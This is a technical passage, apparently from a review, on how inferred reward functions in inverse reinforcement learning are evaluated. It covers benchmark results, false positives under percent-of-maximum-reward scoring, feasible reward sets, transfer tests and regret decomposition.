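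A fairer baseline for the learning methods would check whether the demonstrator acts randomly, which is visible in a full policy, then assume Boltzmann rationality if it does and optimality if it doesn't. This rule would average 85.7%, less than one point behind Algorithm 2 and about four behind Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1's lead comes from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated demonstrators, where it scores above 98% and the rule scores about 76%. On the other ten demonstrators, they are nearly equal, at 87.7% and 87.6%. The results for the two noisy demonstrators are the best evidence in the study that learning a bias can improve results.

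The advantage of knowing some true rewards comes from the same two demonstrators. Shah told Filan that he had expected this knowledge to help significantly and was surprised that it helped only a little. Algorithm 2 scores higher than Algorithm 1 on six of the twelve demonstrators. Shah and colleagues attribute this to Algorithm 2 starting from the assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal, which is true of most of them.

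### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues also measured how much the network's approximate planning lowered performance. They replaced it with value iteration, modified so that gradient descent could work through it. The modified version takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the action values instead of their maximum. For values of 3 and 1, that gives log(e³ + e¹) = 3.13, which is close to the maximum but changes smoothly with both values.

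For an optimal demonstrator, this exact model of an optimal planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1. The paper's text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the full results list that figure under a variant that alternates between training the network and training the rewards. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as training them jointly, which scored 88.5%. The gap between the exact model and Algorithm 2 is therefore still large, but it is 9.6 points rather than 11.9.

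Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. For noise-free demonstrators, the full results support this even more strongly than the one comparison in the text. On the five biased demonstrators in this group, the exact model averages 95.3% of the maximum reward even though it is wrong about how they plan, while Algorithm 1, which learns how they plan, averages 86.5%.

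The conclusion doesn't hold for noisy demonstrators. The exact model scores 8.7% on the Boltzmann demonstrator and averages 48.1% over the six noisy ones, about half of Algorithm 1's 92.5%. Over all twelve demonstrators it averages 71.9%, worse than the network trained on Boltzmann-rational agents. An exact planner helps only when its assumption about noise is roughly right. The published results don't include an exact Boltzmann-rational model, the obvious comparison for Algorithm 1 on these demonstrators.

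Part of the network's loss may come from its size. It performed ten iterations of planning, and on a 14 × 14 grid with walls, the route to a distant reward can take more than ten moves. Shah told Filan that such a network can represent optimal planning only if its horizon is long enough, and that he thought his network's horizon was too short. He had also found that the original design could not represent optimal planning on these grids. Adding another layer to process the reward fixed this, and the trained network then worked much better.

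### A rerun without a planner

Shah and colleagues expected their approach to become practical as differentiable planners improved. Schwarzer and colleagues instead removed the planner from reward inference. They included their rerun of the benchmark in a revised version of their paper, which they prepared for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026.

Their network takes the demonstrator's policy as input and outputs a reward for every square. The input for each square is the action probabilities, the square's coordinates and whether it is a wall. The network learns from grids with known rewards by minimising the squared error of its predictions, just as an image-processing network learns to label pixels. It has no model of how the demonstrator plans. Inferring a new reward takes one pass through the network, whereas Algorithm 1 has to run gradient descent.

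In each trial, Schwarzer and colleagues used 5,000 grids for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They report scores near the maximum for every class of suboptimal demonstrator, and scores at least as high as Algorithm 1's for all twelve demonstrators. They present the scores in a bar chart without exact figures. It is unclear whether they reran Algorithm 2, because the chart's caption lists a method that learns the planner and a bias together, but the appendix mentions only Algorithm 1 and the two baselines.

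Training on squared error works even though squared error is a poor way to compare two rewards. The prediction that minimises expected squared error is the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Ramachandran and Amir showed that planning for this average gives the lowest expected loss. Schwarzer and colleagues generalise that result and prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, their method's plans approach the highest expected return that the observed behaviour allows.

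The rerun undermines the most pessimistic part of Shah and colleagues' 2019 conclusion, that for the foreseeable future agents would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known human biases. On their benchmark, a method with no built-in knowledge of biases or planning now scores close to the maximum, using no more known rewards than Algorithm 1 had. The main obstacle seems to have been inferring rewards through an approximate planner, as Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture, rather than a lack of information in the behaviour.

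Another possible reason for the improvement is that the network learned what the reward maps look like, which is separate from learning about planners. Algorithm 1 can assign any reward to any square, but a network trained on thousands of reward maps can learn that only seven squares have rewards. Testing the trained network on grids with, say, twenty rewarded squares would show how much it relies on this.

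The rerun doesn't help an observer who knows none of the rewards, which is the situation Algorithm 2 was meant for. The direct network also needs its training and test behaviour to come from the same kind of demonstrator, and every demonstrator in the benchmark is simulated. People's rewards are hard to obtain. Shah called assuming they are known unrealistic in practice, though Filan pointed out that economists can get close by paying people in lottery tickets. For anyone who wants the prize, two tickets are worth twice as much as one because they double the chance of winning.

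### Do other measures agree?

Algorithm 1 scored higher on noisy demonstrators than on noise-free ones. Noise can help because it shows how much better the best action is, whereas a noise-free policy shows only which action is best. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks one of two actions 73% of the time, an observer who knows how its noise works can calculate that the action is worth 1 more than the other.

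Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) later found in *Human irrationality* that many biases can have this effect. To see how much a correct demonstrator model could achieve, they gave the observer the exact model instead of making it learn one. They mainly measured *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer assigns to the true reward after seeing the behaviour, so lower is better. Their smallest environments had 64 possible rewards, so an observer that spread its belief evenly over them would have a log loss of log 64, or about 4.16.

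Of eight types of irrationality tested at various strengths, seven had at least one setting that, with enough data, made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did. The eighth distorted how the demonstrator perceived gains and losses.

They also proved that noise can be arbitrarily more informative than rationality, using a choice between an action with reward θ, a positive whole number, and an action with zero reward. A rational agent always picks the first action, so its choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational agent at the standard noise level picks it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 88% if θ is 2, so its policy reveals θ exactly.

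Percent of maximum reward would not measure this gain in information, because the planner takes the first action and scores 100% with any positive guess at θ. The exact value of θ matters only if the reward has to guide decisions elsewhere, and Chan and colleagues construct changes in the dynamics that make it matter.

One study compared log loss with other measures in a simulated driving task, where a car merges into a lane between two others. The simulated driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, with shorter horizons meaning more myopia. Cosine similarity measures how closely the inferred reward weights match the direction of the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The return is scaled so that the optimal trajectory gets 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed gets 0, which makes it a version of percent of maximum reward with an explicit zero point.

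| Driver's horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Normalised return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

All three measures rank the horizon of 7 last, but log loss and cosine similarity are best at a horizon of 3, while the return is best at 5. This difference is weak evidence about the measures, because the returns come from a single true reward and have no error margins. The car also can't plan exactly, so planning errors may account for some of the lost return.

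The sizes of the differences reveal more than their order. For the log loss column, the observer had four candidate rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about its speed. Guessing among them would give a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, so a value of 1.383 means that the behaviour at horizon 7 was almost uninformative, with the driver merging in much the same way whatever its speed preference. The reward inferred at that horizon still achieved 86% of the optimal return, even though its weights pointed in a very different direction from the true ones.

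That 86% may be too optimistic. Chan and colleagues used one inference method for the log loss and another for the other two columns, and they started the second method's search at the true reward weights, which no observer could do in practice.

Log loss can also make inference look much worse than the return does. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational can be worse than making no inference. For example, an observer with 64 candidate rewards might assign a probability of 1% to the true reward and 99% to another that leads to the same plan. Its log loss would be 4.6, worse than the 4.16 for an even spread, but planning for the reward it favours would score 100%. Shah and colleagues' exact model likewise scored at least 96% on four of the five biased, noise-free demonstrators, despite its wrong assumption about how they plan.

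A wrong model of the demonstrator can still reduce return when it changes which reward looks best, as it did for the myopic robot in the corridor. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the observer wrongly treats a myopic demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational.

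## What can be wrong with a reward that scores 100%?

An inferred reward scores 100% if the planner's policy for it is also optimal for the true reward, from the start states and under the dynamics that the evaluator tested. The inferred reward can still be wrong about the rest of the *policy ordering*, which ranks every policy from best to worst, and about the values of states that the planner's policy never visits.

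In the corridor with true reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 3), an agent that starts on square 2 walks right and never visits square 1. An inferred reward of (x, 0, 0, 0, 3) scores 100% for any x below 2.43, where staying on square 1 becomes as good as walking right, so x = −1,000 scores the same as the true value of 1. If something later blocks the way to square 5, an agent with the true reward will settle on square 1 and collect 10, while an agent with x = −1,000 will avoid square 1 and collect nothing.

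### Closing option A

In the three-option example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 10, 6 and −10. R1 values them at 10, −10 and 6, which swaps B and C, but it scores 100%. R2 values them at 8, 9 and −10, which is much closer to the true rewards, but it scores 60%.

Suppose A is no longer available. The best remaining option is B, which gives 6. An agent planning with R1 picks C and gets −10, for a score of −167%. An agent planning with R2 picks B and scores 100%.

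Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but puts C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. They call the original good result a *false positive*.

The number of strict rankings that put A first grows from two with three options to 362,880 with ten, and all of them score 100% as long as A remains available.

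### Finding the best square is nearly enough

Shah and colleagues hypothesize that an agent can perform near-optimally on their gridworlds knowing only where the best reward is, by going there and staying. Arithmetic supports this. With the discount factor of 0.95 from the later rerun, collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 20, while crossing a square with a reward of −1 lowers the total by at most 1.

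A high score on these grids therefore shows that the method usually found the best square, but it is weak evidence about the other six squares with rewards. Even the 98.1% that the exact planner achieved for an optimal demonstrator could come from reward maps that are wrong about most of those six.

An evaluator could check this by closing the best square in each grid and scoring the same inferred rewards again, which takes two more planning runs per grid and no new demonstrations. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in a separate test, but there they measured how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions, not how much reward a new plan would earn.

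### The feasible reward set

Suppose that the demonstrator is optimal and never acts randomly. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which its policy is optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for this set in tasks of fixed length. With discounting, the formula becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − L(s, a)

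V(s) is the return the demonstrator's policy earns from state s. L(s, a) is the return an agent loses by taking action a once and then going back to that policy. V can be any function of the state. L must be zero for the actions the demonstrator takes, but can be any non-negative number for the others.

In the three-option example, the task ends after one choice, so each option's reward is V minus its loss. Under the true reward, V is 10, and the losses are 4 for B and 20 for C. R1 has the same V but swaps the losses, so it stays in the feasible set. R2 is outside the set because picking B instead of A would have a loss of −1.

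The formula also shows why the feasible set is much larger than the set of rewards with the true policy ordering. A reward makes the demonstrator optimal as long as its losses are non-negative. Having the true policy ordering is a stricter condition. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies all its losses by that constant, and potential shaping changes only V, so if the agent can reach every state, a reward has the true policy ordering only if its losses are in the same proportions as the true ones.

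The corridor has five squares and three actions, so a reward for each combination consists of 15 numbers, which we can describe as five values of V and ten losses. If a reward must preserve the policy ordering, we can choose only six numbers freely, the five values and one common scale for the losses. All 15 can vary, subject to ten inequalities, if the reward only has to keep the demonstrator optimal. The rewards that score 100% can vary even more, because the plan only has to behave well in the states it reaches from the tested start.

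Metelli and colleagues respond by estimating the whole feasible set instead of picking one reward from it. They judge the estimate by comparing it with the true set and taking the largest distance from any reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other. This keeps the uncertainty about B and C visible, but someone still has to choose a reward before an agent can plan.

### What a noisy demonstrator adds

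As with the Boltzmann-rational demonstrators earlier, random choices reveal how much worse the other actions are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if an agent gains from keeping its choices random, the rewards that fit its policy π are exactly

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ measures how much the agent gains from randomness, and v can be any function of the state. The observed probabilities have taken the place of the unknown losses. In the corridor, this leaves five free numbers instead of 15.

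Under the original dynamics, these five numbers only add potential shaping, so they don't change the policy ordering. They can change it when the dynamics change, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping preserves the ordering under any dynamics if it uses the state that the agent actually reaches, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action can have the next state from the old dynamics built into it.

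For example, the shaped corridor reward from earlier, which gives 7 for stepping right from square 2, scores 100% in the original corridor. Suppose it is stored as a table of squares and actions, and a wall is then added between squares 2 and 3. Pushing against the wall leaves the agent on square 2, but the table still gives 7 for each push, for a discounted total of 70. The planner therefore pushes forever and earns a true return of 0, although moving to square 1 would have earned 10. If the shaping had used the square actually reached, each push would have given −2 and the planner would have moved to square 1.

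### Demonstrations under different conditions

A second demonstrator helps because one demonstrator's choices can fit more than one set of reward values. Suppose the first demonstrator chooses between a reward r now and a reward m one step later, with λ equal to 1. The log odds of its taking the immediate reward are r − γm, where γ is its discount factor. If γ is 0.9 and it takes the immediate reward 31% of the time, then r − 0.9m = −0.8. The true values, r = 1 and m = 2, fit this equation, but so do r = 10 and m = 12. Both pairs make waiting the better choice, so the wrong pair scores 100%. If the delay grows to two steps, however, a planner with the wrong pair takes the immediate reward. It earns 1 when waiting would have earned 1.62, so it scores 62%.

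A second demonstrator with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5 takes each reward half the time. This gives a second equation, r − 0.5m = 0, and only r = 1 and m = 2 satisfy both equations.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, the behavior of two such demonstrators determines the reward up to an added constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ enough for the resulting linear equations to have a unique solution. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts.

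These guarantees don't cover states that the demonstrators can't reach. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the equations are close to having several solutions, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

The observer also has to know the discount factors. In the example above, an observer who wrongly assumes 0.8 and 0.6 would find r = 2.4 and m = 4, which fit both demonstrators perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports a toy task with two experts in which every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that reproduced both experts' policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors had a reward that fit.

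If a demonstrator never acts randomly, the observer can learn more by choosing the environments. In the three-option example, closing A and watching the demonstrator pick B rules out R1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an observer who can put the demonstrator in any environment. The number of environments this observer needs to determine a reward on d states to within ε grows only with log(d/ε).

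So few environments could be enough if the observer uses a halving search. The demonstrator chooses between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. With the true rewards, the gamble is worth 20p − 10, which equals B's reward of 6 when p is 0.8. The observer learns from each choice whether p is above or below that point, and can then halve the range that contains it. Ten choices are enough to locate B's reward to within a thousandth of the gap between A's and C's.

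Demonstrators who make mistakes can also help if the observer knows how large the mistakes can be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how much return they lose. Suppose one demonstrator picks B, and the observer knows that this choice loses at most 4. Under R1 the loss would be 20, so the observer can discard R1.

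Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, and that the set shrinks if a new demonstrator takes previously unseen actions and has a small enough limit on its loss. But a reward that is the same everywhere, such as the all-zero reward discussed earlier, always stays in the set. Their main guarantees limit how suboptimal the best demonstrator could be under any remaining reward, but don't ensure that the remaining rewards rank all other policies correctly.

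### Transfer tests

An evaluator can look for false positives directly with a *transfer test*, planning on the inferred reward in an environment whose dynamics or start states differ from those of the demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues credit Fu and colleagues with this refinement.

Fu and colleagues used it to test *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL). AIRL alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the expert's moves from an agent's and training the agent to fool the classifier. It builds the classifier around a function with two parts:

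f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward to keep, and h is meant to absorb any shaping. In the version designed for transfer, g depends only on the state, so unlike the table in the wall example, it can't store rewards for particular actions.

They ran three transfer tests. In each, they learned a reward in a training environment, changed the dynamics, and optimised a new policy for that reward.

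- **Random tasks:** These had 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities, and only actions taken in one particular state earned a reward. After Fu and colleagues replaced the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal performance. A reward that could depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random.
- **A maze:** The agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The versions with action-dependent rewards encouraged the old route, which was now blocked.
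- **A four-legged simulated robot:** The robot, called an ant, learned to run forwards, then had to move with two shrunken, disabled front legs. Training on the state-only AIRL reward gave an average return of 130.3 over five runs, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot by GAIL, an imitation method that doesn't recover a reward, scored −58.8.

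Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour in these tests as optimal or near-optimal. That description fits the random tasks, but the ant reached only 41% of the return it earned when trained on the true reward. Both returns come from trained policies, so the gap may partly reflect how well the training went. The ant still crawled forward on its hind legs, while the alternatives did not move forward.

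A test in the original environment can give the lowest score to the method that transfers best. On a standard ant task with no change in dynamics, GAIL reached 88% of the expert's return, action-dependent AIRL 81%, and state-only AIRL, which transfers best, 71%. These figures, however, are for the policies that the methods trained during imitation.

Fu and colleagues prove that the state-only restriction recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward is also state-only, the demonstrator acts partly at random in the way their model assumes, and the dynamics connect the states closely enough.

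Without the randomness, the guarantee fails even in the corridor. The rewards (1, 0, 0, 0, 3) and (2, 0, 0, 0, 3) are both state-only, and both make walking right optimal from every square. If two empty squares are added before the last one, walking right from square 2 is worth 19.7 under either reward, while moving to square 1 and staying there is worth 10 under the first and 20 under the second. An agent that optimizes the second reward therefore steps left, and it scores 51% when evaluated on the first.

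Metelli and colleagues show that when rewards can depend only on the state, a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can greatly change the set of feasible rewards.

In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tried to avoid the restriction. Their method bases the reward on a learned representation of states and actions that contains as little information about the dynamics as possible. They report higher returns than leading adversarial methods in four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics.

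### What averaging can repair

Shah and colleagues averaged their scores over many grids, but this didn't protect against false positives, because they tested each inferred reward only on the grid it was inferred from. Such an average shows how often a method finds a good plan, but every inferred reward could still fail if a wall moved.

Testing one inferred reward in many environments is more informative because a new environment can require a new comparison between options. The table shows what happens to R1 and R2 when different options are available.

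| Options open | Score of R1 | Score of R2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 100% | 60% |
| A and B | 100% | 60% |
| A and C | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | −167% | 100% |
| Mean | 33% | 80% |

R2 now scores higher, but the result depends on the mix of environments. If A is closed in only one environment out of 100 and all three options are open in the rest, R1 averages 97% and R2 averages 60%. The mean may be the right comparison for someone who expects that mix and can tolerate an occasional −10. For anyone who can't tolerate that, the lowest score is more useful, and it is −167% for R1 and 60% for R2.

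A perfect average can also leave errors undetected. An inferred reward of (10, −5, −10) scores 100% in all four environments because it ranks the three options correctly. But suppose an agent must choose between B and a door that leads to A or C with equal probability. Under the inferred reward, the door has an expected value of 0 and B has a value of −5, so the agent takes the door. The door's expected true reward is 0, compared with 6 for B.

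Adding environments helps only if they test something new. Gleave and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so every inferred reward has zero regret. Including many such environments would raise the average score without testing the reward.

A low transfer score doesn't necessarily mean the IRL method made a mistake. A demonstrator that always picks A gives no information about whether B is better than C, so when A closes, the score depends on the method's default assumptions. Picking between B and C at random would earn −2 on average, or −33%, which is a fairer baseline than 100% for a method given only demonstrations of A. An evaluator who wants to know whether the method used its evidence well needs demonstrations that contain some evidence about the choices in the test.

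### When the objection has no force

False positives don't matter if the agent will use the reward only in the environment where the evaluator tested it. If A always stays open, an agent with R1 behaves just as well as an agent with the true reward.

The environment has to stay the same in every respect that affects the plan, including the start states, the dynamics, the available options and the discount factor. A robot's warehouse with a fixed layout might meet this condition until someone blocks an aisle.

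Economists often infer rewards because they want to predict behaviour after conditions change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour can mislead. To predict how people will respond to a new tax, an economist needs to know what they would choose among options they don't yet face. A score of 100% under the old tax is little evidence that the inferred reward predicts those choices correctly.

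## What can cause a low score?

A bad reward and a bad planner can produce the same low score. R2 assigns rewards of 8, 9 and −10 to A, B and C, so a working planner picks B and earns 6 out of a possible 10, or 60%. Suppose another method gets the rewards nearly right, at 9, 5 and −9, but the planner gets stuck on B. That method also scores 60%. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a *false negative*, because the test rejects a good reward that the planner failed to optimise.

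We can tell the cases apart by splitting the regret into three parts. Let π* be the best plan for the true reward and π̂ the plan that the evaluation planner actually produced. Then

regret = [J(π*; R*) − J(π*; R̂)] + [J(π*; R̂) − J(π̂; R̂)] + [J(π̂; R̂) − J(π̂; R*)]

This always holds because the extra terms cancel. The first bracket is the amount by which R̂ undervalues the best plan, and the third is the amount by which it overvalues the chosen plan. The second is the best plan's value under R̂ minus the chosen plan's, which can be positive only if the planner failed to optimise R̂.

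| Case | Best plan undervalued by | Planner's shortfall under R̂ | Chosen plan overvalued by | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2, working planner | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nearly right reward, stuck planner | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |

The first and third brackets are informative only if R̂ is on the same scale as R*. If R̂ = 100R*, for example, they are −990 and 990. Scaling and potential shaping don't change the sign of the second bracket, so that bracket is the safest of the three to interpret.

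With an exact planner, the second bracket is never positive, so the errors in the other two must add up to at least the regret. R2 undervalues A by 2 and overvalues B by 3. These errors total 5, which is more than the true gap of 4, so R2 ranks B above A. The most common cause of a low score is a reward that ranks two important options in the wrong order, as R2 does.

### When the planner fails

In a small gridworld, an evaluator can practically rule out planner failure. If the last round of value iteration changed no state's value by more than δ, the resulting plan earns at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) less than an optimal plan from any state. For a discount factor γ of 0.95 and a δ of 0.001, that bound is 0.038, and more rounds shrink it further. Shah and colleagues used an optimal planner, so the 8.5% score from assuming that the Boltzmann demonstrator is optimal is due to the inferred reward.

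Robots have continuous positions and speeds, so evaluators typically use deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network policy by trial and error. Training can stall on a mediocre policy, miss a reward that the agent never reached, or stop too early. There is also no general bound on how far the final policy is from optimal.

The first check is to train the same planner on the true reward, with the same settings and training time. Gleave and colleagues did this in Fu and colleagues' maze, averaging over nine random seeds. They also trained policies on four learned rewards and on one they had sabotaged and named Mirage. All the returns are negative, so percentages would be meaningless.

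| Reward used to train the policy | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The planner can solve the original maze, so the maze's difficulty doesn't explain the poor AIRL results. Fu and colleagues had found that state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently, but this retraining did not reproduce that result. The maximum reward is only an estimate, however. With the wall moved, planning with two of the learned rewards scored higher than planning with the true reward, which could not happen if the planning were exact.

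Success on the true reward doesn't guarantee success on R̂ either. Two rewards can have the same optimal policy even though one is much harder to learn from, which is why designers add shaping. The second check therefore compares policies by their return under R̂. For AIRL, the reference can be the policy trained alongside the reward. These policies had true returns of −5.43 for state-only AIRL and −5.05 for the action-dependent version, about as good as the ceiling. If such a policy also has a higher return under R̂ than the retrained one, the retraining failed. If its return under R̂ is lower, the reward ranks a bad policy above a good one. Gleave and colleagues favour the second explanation. They suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the moves that the original policy makes, but not on the different moves of a policy trained from scratch.

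A planner can pass this comparison without having found the best plan for R̂, so the third check is to repeat the training with other seeds. The evaluator should then use the run with the highest return under R̂, since that run came closest to optimising it. Using the run with the highest true return could overstate the quality of R̂, because the planner may have done well in that run only by failing to find what R̂ rewards most.

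### One bad cell

A single wrong reward can cause a low score even when the average error is small. Suppose an agent picks one cell from a grid of 196 and collects its value, and the best cell is worth 10. An IRL method infers the correct reward for 195 cells but infers 12 for the remaining cell, whose true value is −10. The mean absolute error is only 22/196, or about 0.11, but the planner picks the bad cell and earns −10, for a score of −100%.

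The size of the average error has little to do with this result:

| Error in the inferred reward | Mean absolute error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cell worth −10 inferred as 12 | 0.11 | −100% |
| The same cell inferred as 9 | 0.10 | 100% |
| The same cell inferred as −32 | 0.11 | 100% |
| The best cell inferred as −12 | 0.11 | 80% |
| Every cell inferred 2 too low | 2 | 100% |

Overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates because the planner takes a maximum. An underestimate can at worst make the agent miss a good cell and settle for the next best, whereas an overestimate can lead it to the worst cell on the grid. This is more likely in larger environments. If each cell other than the best has an independent 1% chance of a large enough overestimate, a grid of 10 cells has a 9% chance of containing at least one, and a grid of 196 cells has an 86% chance.

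The Mirage reward has this kind of error. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the action-dependent AIRL reward.

Gleave and colleagues added that error by hand, but learned rewards can develop similar ones. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a two-room grid, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. McKinney and colleagues learned the reward from comparisons between pieces of behaviour, rather than from demonstrations, as in IRL. The agent that supplied the behaviour mostly stayed in the inner room, so the data contained little information about the outer room, and the reward network sometimes gave high values there. Some new policies computed for the frozen reward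 did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues solved for these policies directly instead of training them, so planner failure is an unlikely explanation. When they averaged five reward networks, the erroneous high values shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original agent.

If only a few overestimates cause the damage, correcting them may be enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and adjusts the reward where it disagrees with those preferences. It favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising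 it for the better behaviour. On benchmarks built around exploitable rewards, it matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch.

An evaluator who knows the true reward can use a similar idea to measure how local an error is. The evaluator corrects R̂ in the states the current plan visits, plans again, and counts the rounds until the score recovers. In the example above, one correction is enough. If the method had inferred the opposite of the true reward, each correction would only send the planner to the next-worst cell.

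### When a small error guarantees a small loss

A small average error guarantees a small regret only if the training data cover the places where the planner will go. To make this precise, let ε be the mean absolute error over the training data. Suppose that, at every time step, the probability of any transition under the best plan or the chosen plan is at most K times its share of the data. Each plan's expected error per step is then at most Kε, so

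regret ≤ 2Kε/(1 − γ)

In the grid, a plan can spend all its time on a cell that makes up 1/196 of the data, so K is 196. Multiplying the mean error of 0.11 by 196 gives the full error of 22 that averaging had hidden. If the plan makes a transition that never appears in the data, no value of K is large enough, so the guarantee no longer holds. This is a problem for IRL because nobody knows where the planner will go until the method has inferred the reward.

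Gleave and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for EPIC, their distance that ignores scaling and shaping:

regret ≤ 16K‖R*‖₂/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance

The factor K can make this bound very loose. On a 14 × 14 grid with five actions, uniform coverage of every conceivable transition gives a K of up to 196² × 5, or about 192,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the multiplier in front of the reward's size and the distance is then about 61 million. If every move succeeds and the data include only possible transitions, K falls to at most 980 and the multiplier to about 314,000. A bound this loose still shows that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it is no use for predicting the score from a realistic distance.

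Errors outside the data can also be harmless. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), rewards learned from an expert's transitions closely matched the true reward on those transitions but differed significantly elsewhere. In one gridworld, adding a second goal block distorted the learned reward's outputs, but the reward still led to a good policy.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give a guarantee that needs much less coverage. It has two conditions:

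- For some near-optimal policy π, the values under the true and estimated rewards differ by at most ε on average, at every time step.
- The estimated reward never exceeds the true reward, for any state, action or time step.

If π is within ε̄ of optimal and the planner gets within ε′ of the best return under the estimate, the regret is at most ε + ε′ + 2ε̄.

This works because each of the three brackets has an upper bound. If π is exactly optimal, ε̄ is zero, so the first bracket is at most ε by the first condition. The second is at most ε′, the planner's own error. The third can't be positive, because under the second condition R̂ is never too high and so can't overvalue any plan. Without that condition, nothing limits the third bracket. The grid with one bad cell satisfies the first condition perfectly, since R̂ is exactly right about the best cell, but its regret is still 20.

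Zhao and colleagues meet the second condition, which they call monotonicity, by subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward. The penalty is larger for actions that appear less often in the data. They say monotonicity is necessary for the guarantee, but a reward can score well without it. For example, 100R* violates monotonicity wherever the true reward is positive and still scores 100%.

The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues also covers only part of the IRL problem. In the feasible-set formula, each choice of V and L gives one reward that fits the demonstrator. Their analysis compares that reward with its estimate from limited data, using the same V and L for both. It doesn't help anyone choose the V and L that match what the demonstrator wants.

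### Rewards for simulated robot arms

Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments with robot arms in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks, show that these causes can be hard to tell apart. On the pick-and-place task mentioned earlier, the rewards inferred from gestures led to a goal proximity of 0.822, compared with 0.903 for the true reward. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator all scored zero or below, as expected, since the demonstrator never picks anything up.

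Dividing 0.822 by 0.903 gives 91%, but this is not percent of maximum reward. The true reward in this task includes detailed rewards for grasping and a large bonus for success, while goal proximity measures only distance. An arm that carries the object most of the way but never places it would have high goal proximity without earning the bonus.

The gap of 0.081 is also uncertain. Over 30 trials, the standard errors are 0.051 for the inferred rewards and 0.011 for the true one, so the gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The larger error for the inferred rewards means their results varied much more between trials, as they would if most trials went well and a few failed badly.

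The inferred rewards got much worse with less training data. In this test, the demonstrator's arm circled around the wrong position, and Schwarzer and colleagues varied both the number of training tasks and the number of states with known rewards in each:

| Training tasks | 100 states per task | 1,000 states per task | 10,000 states per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
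| 320 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The ceiling is again 0.90, so the planner can do the task when it has the right reward. On the easier task of reaching for a point, where the ceiling is 0.96, the smallest dataset still gave a score of 0.50 and the largest gave 0.93.

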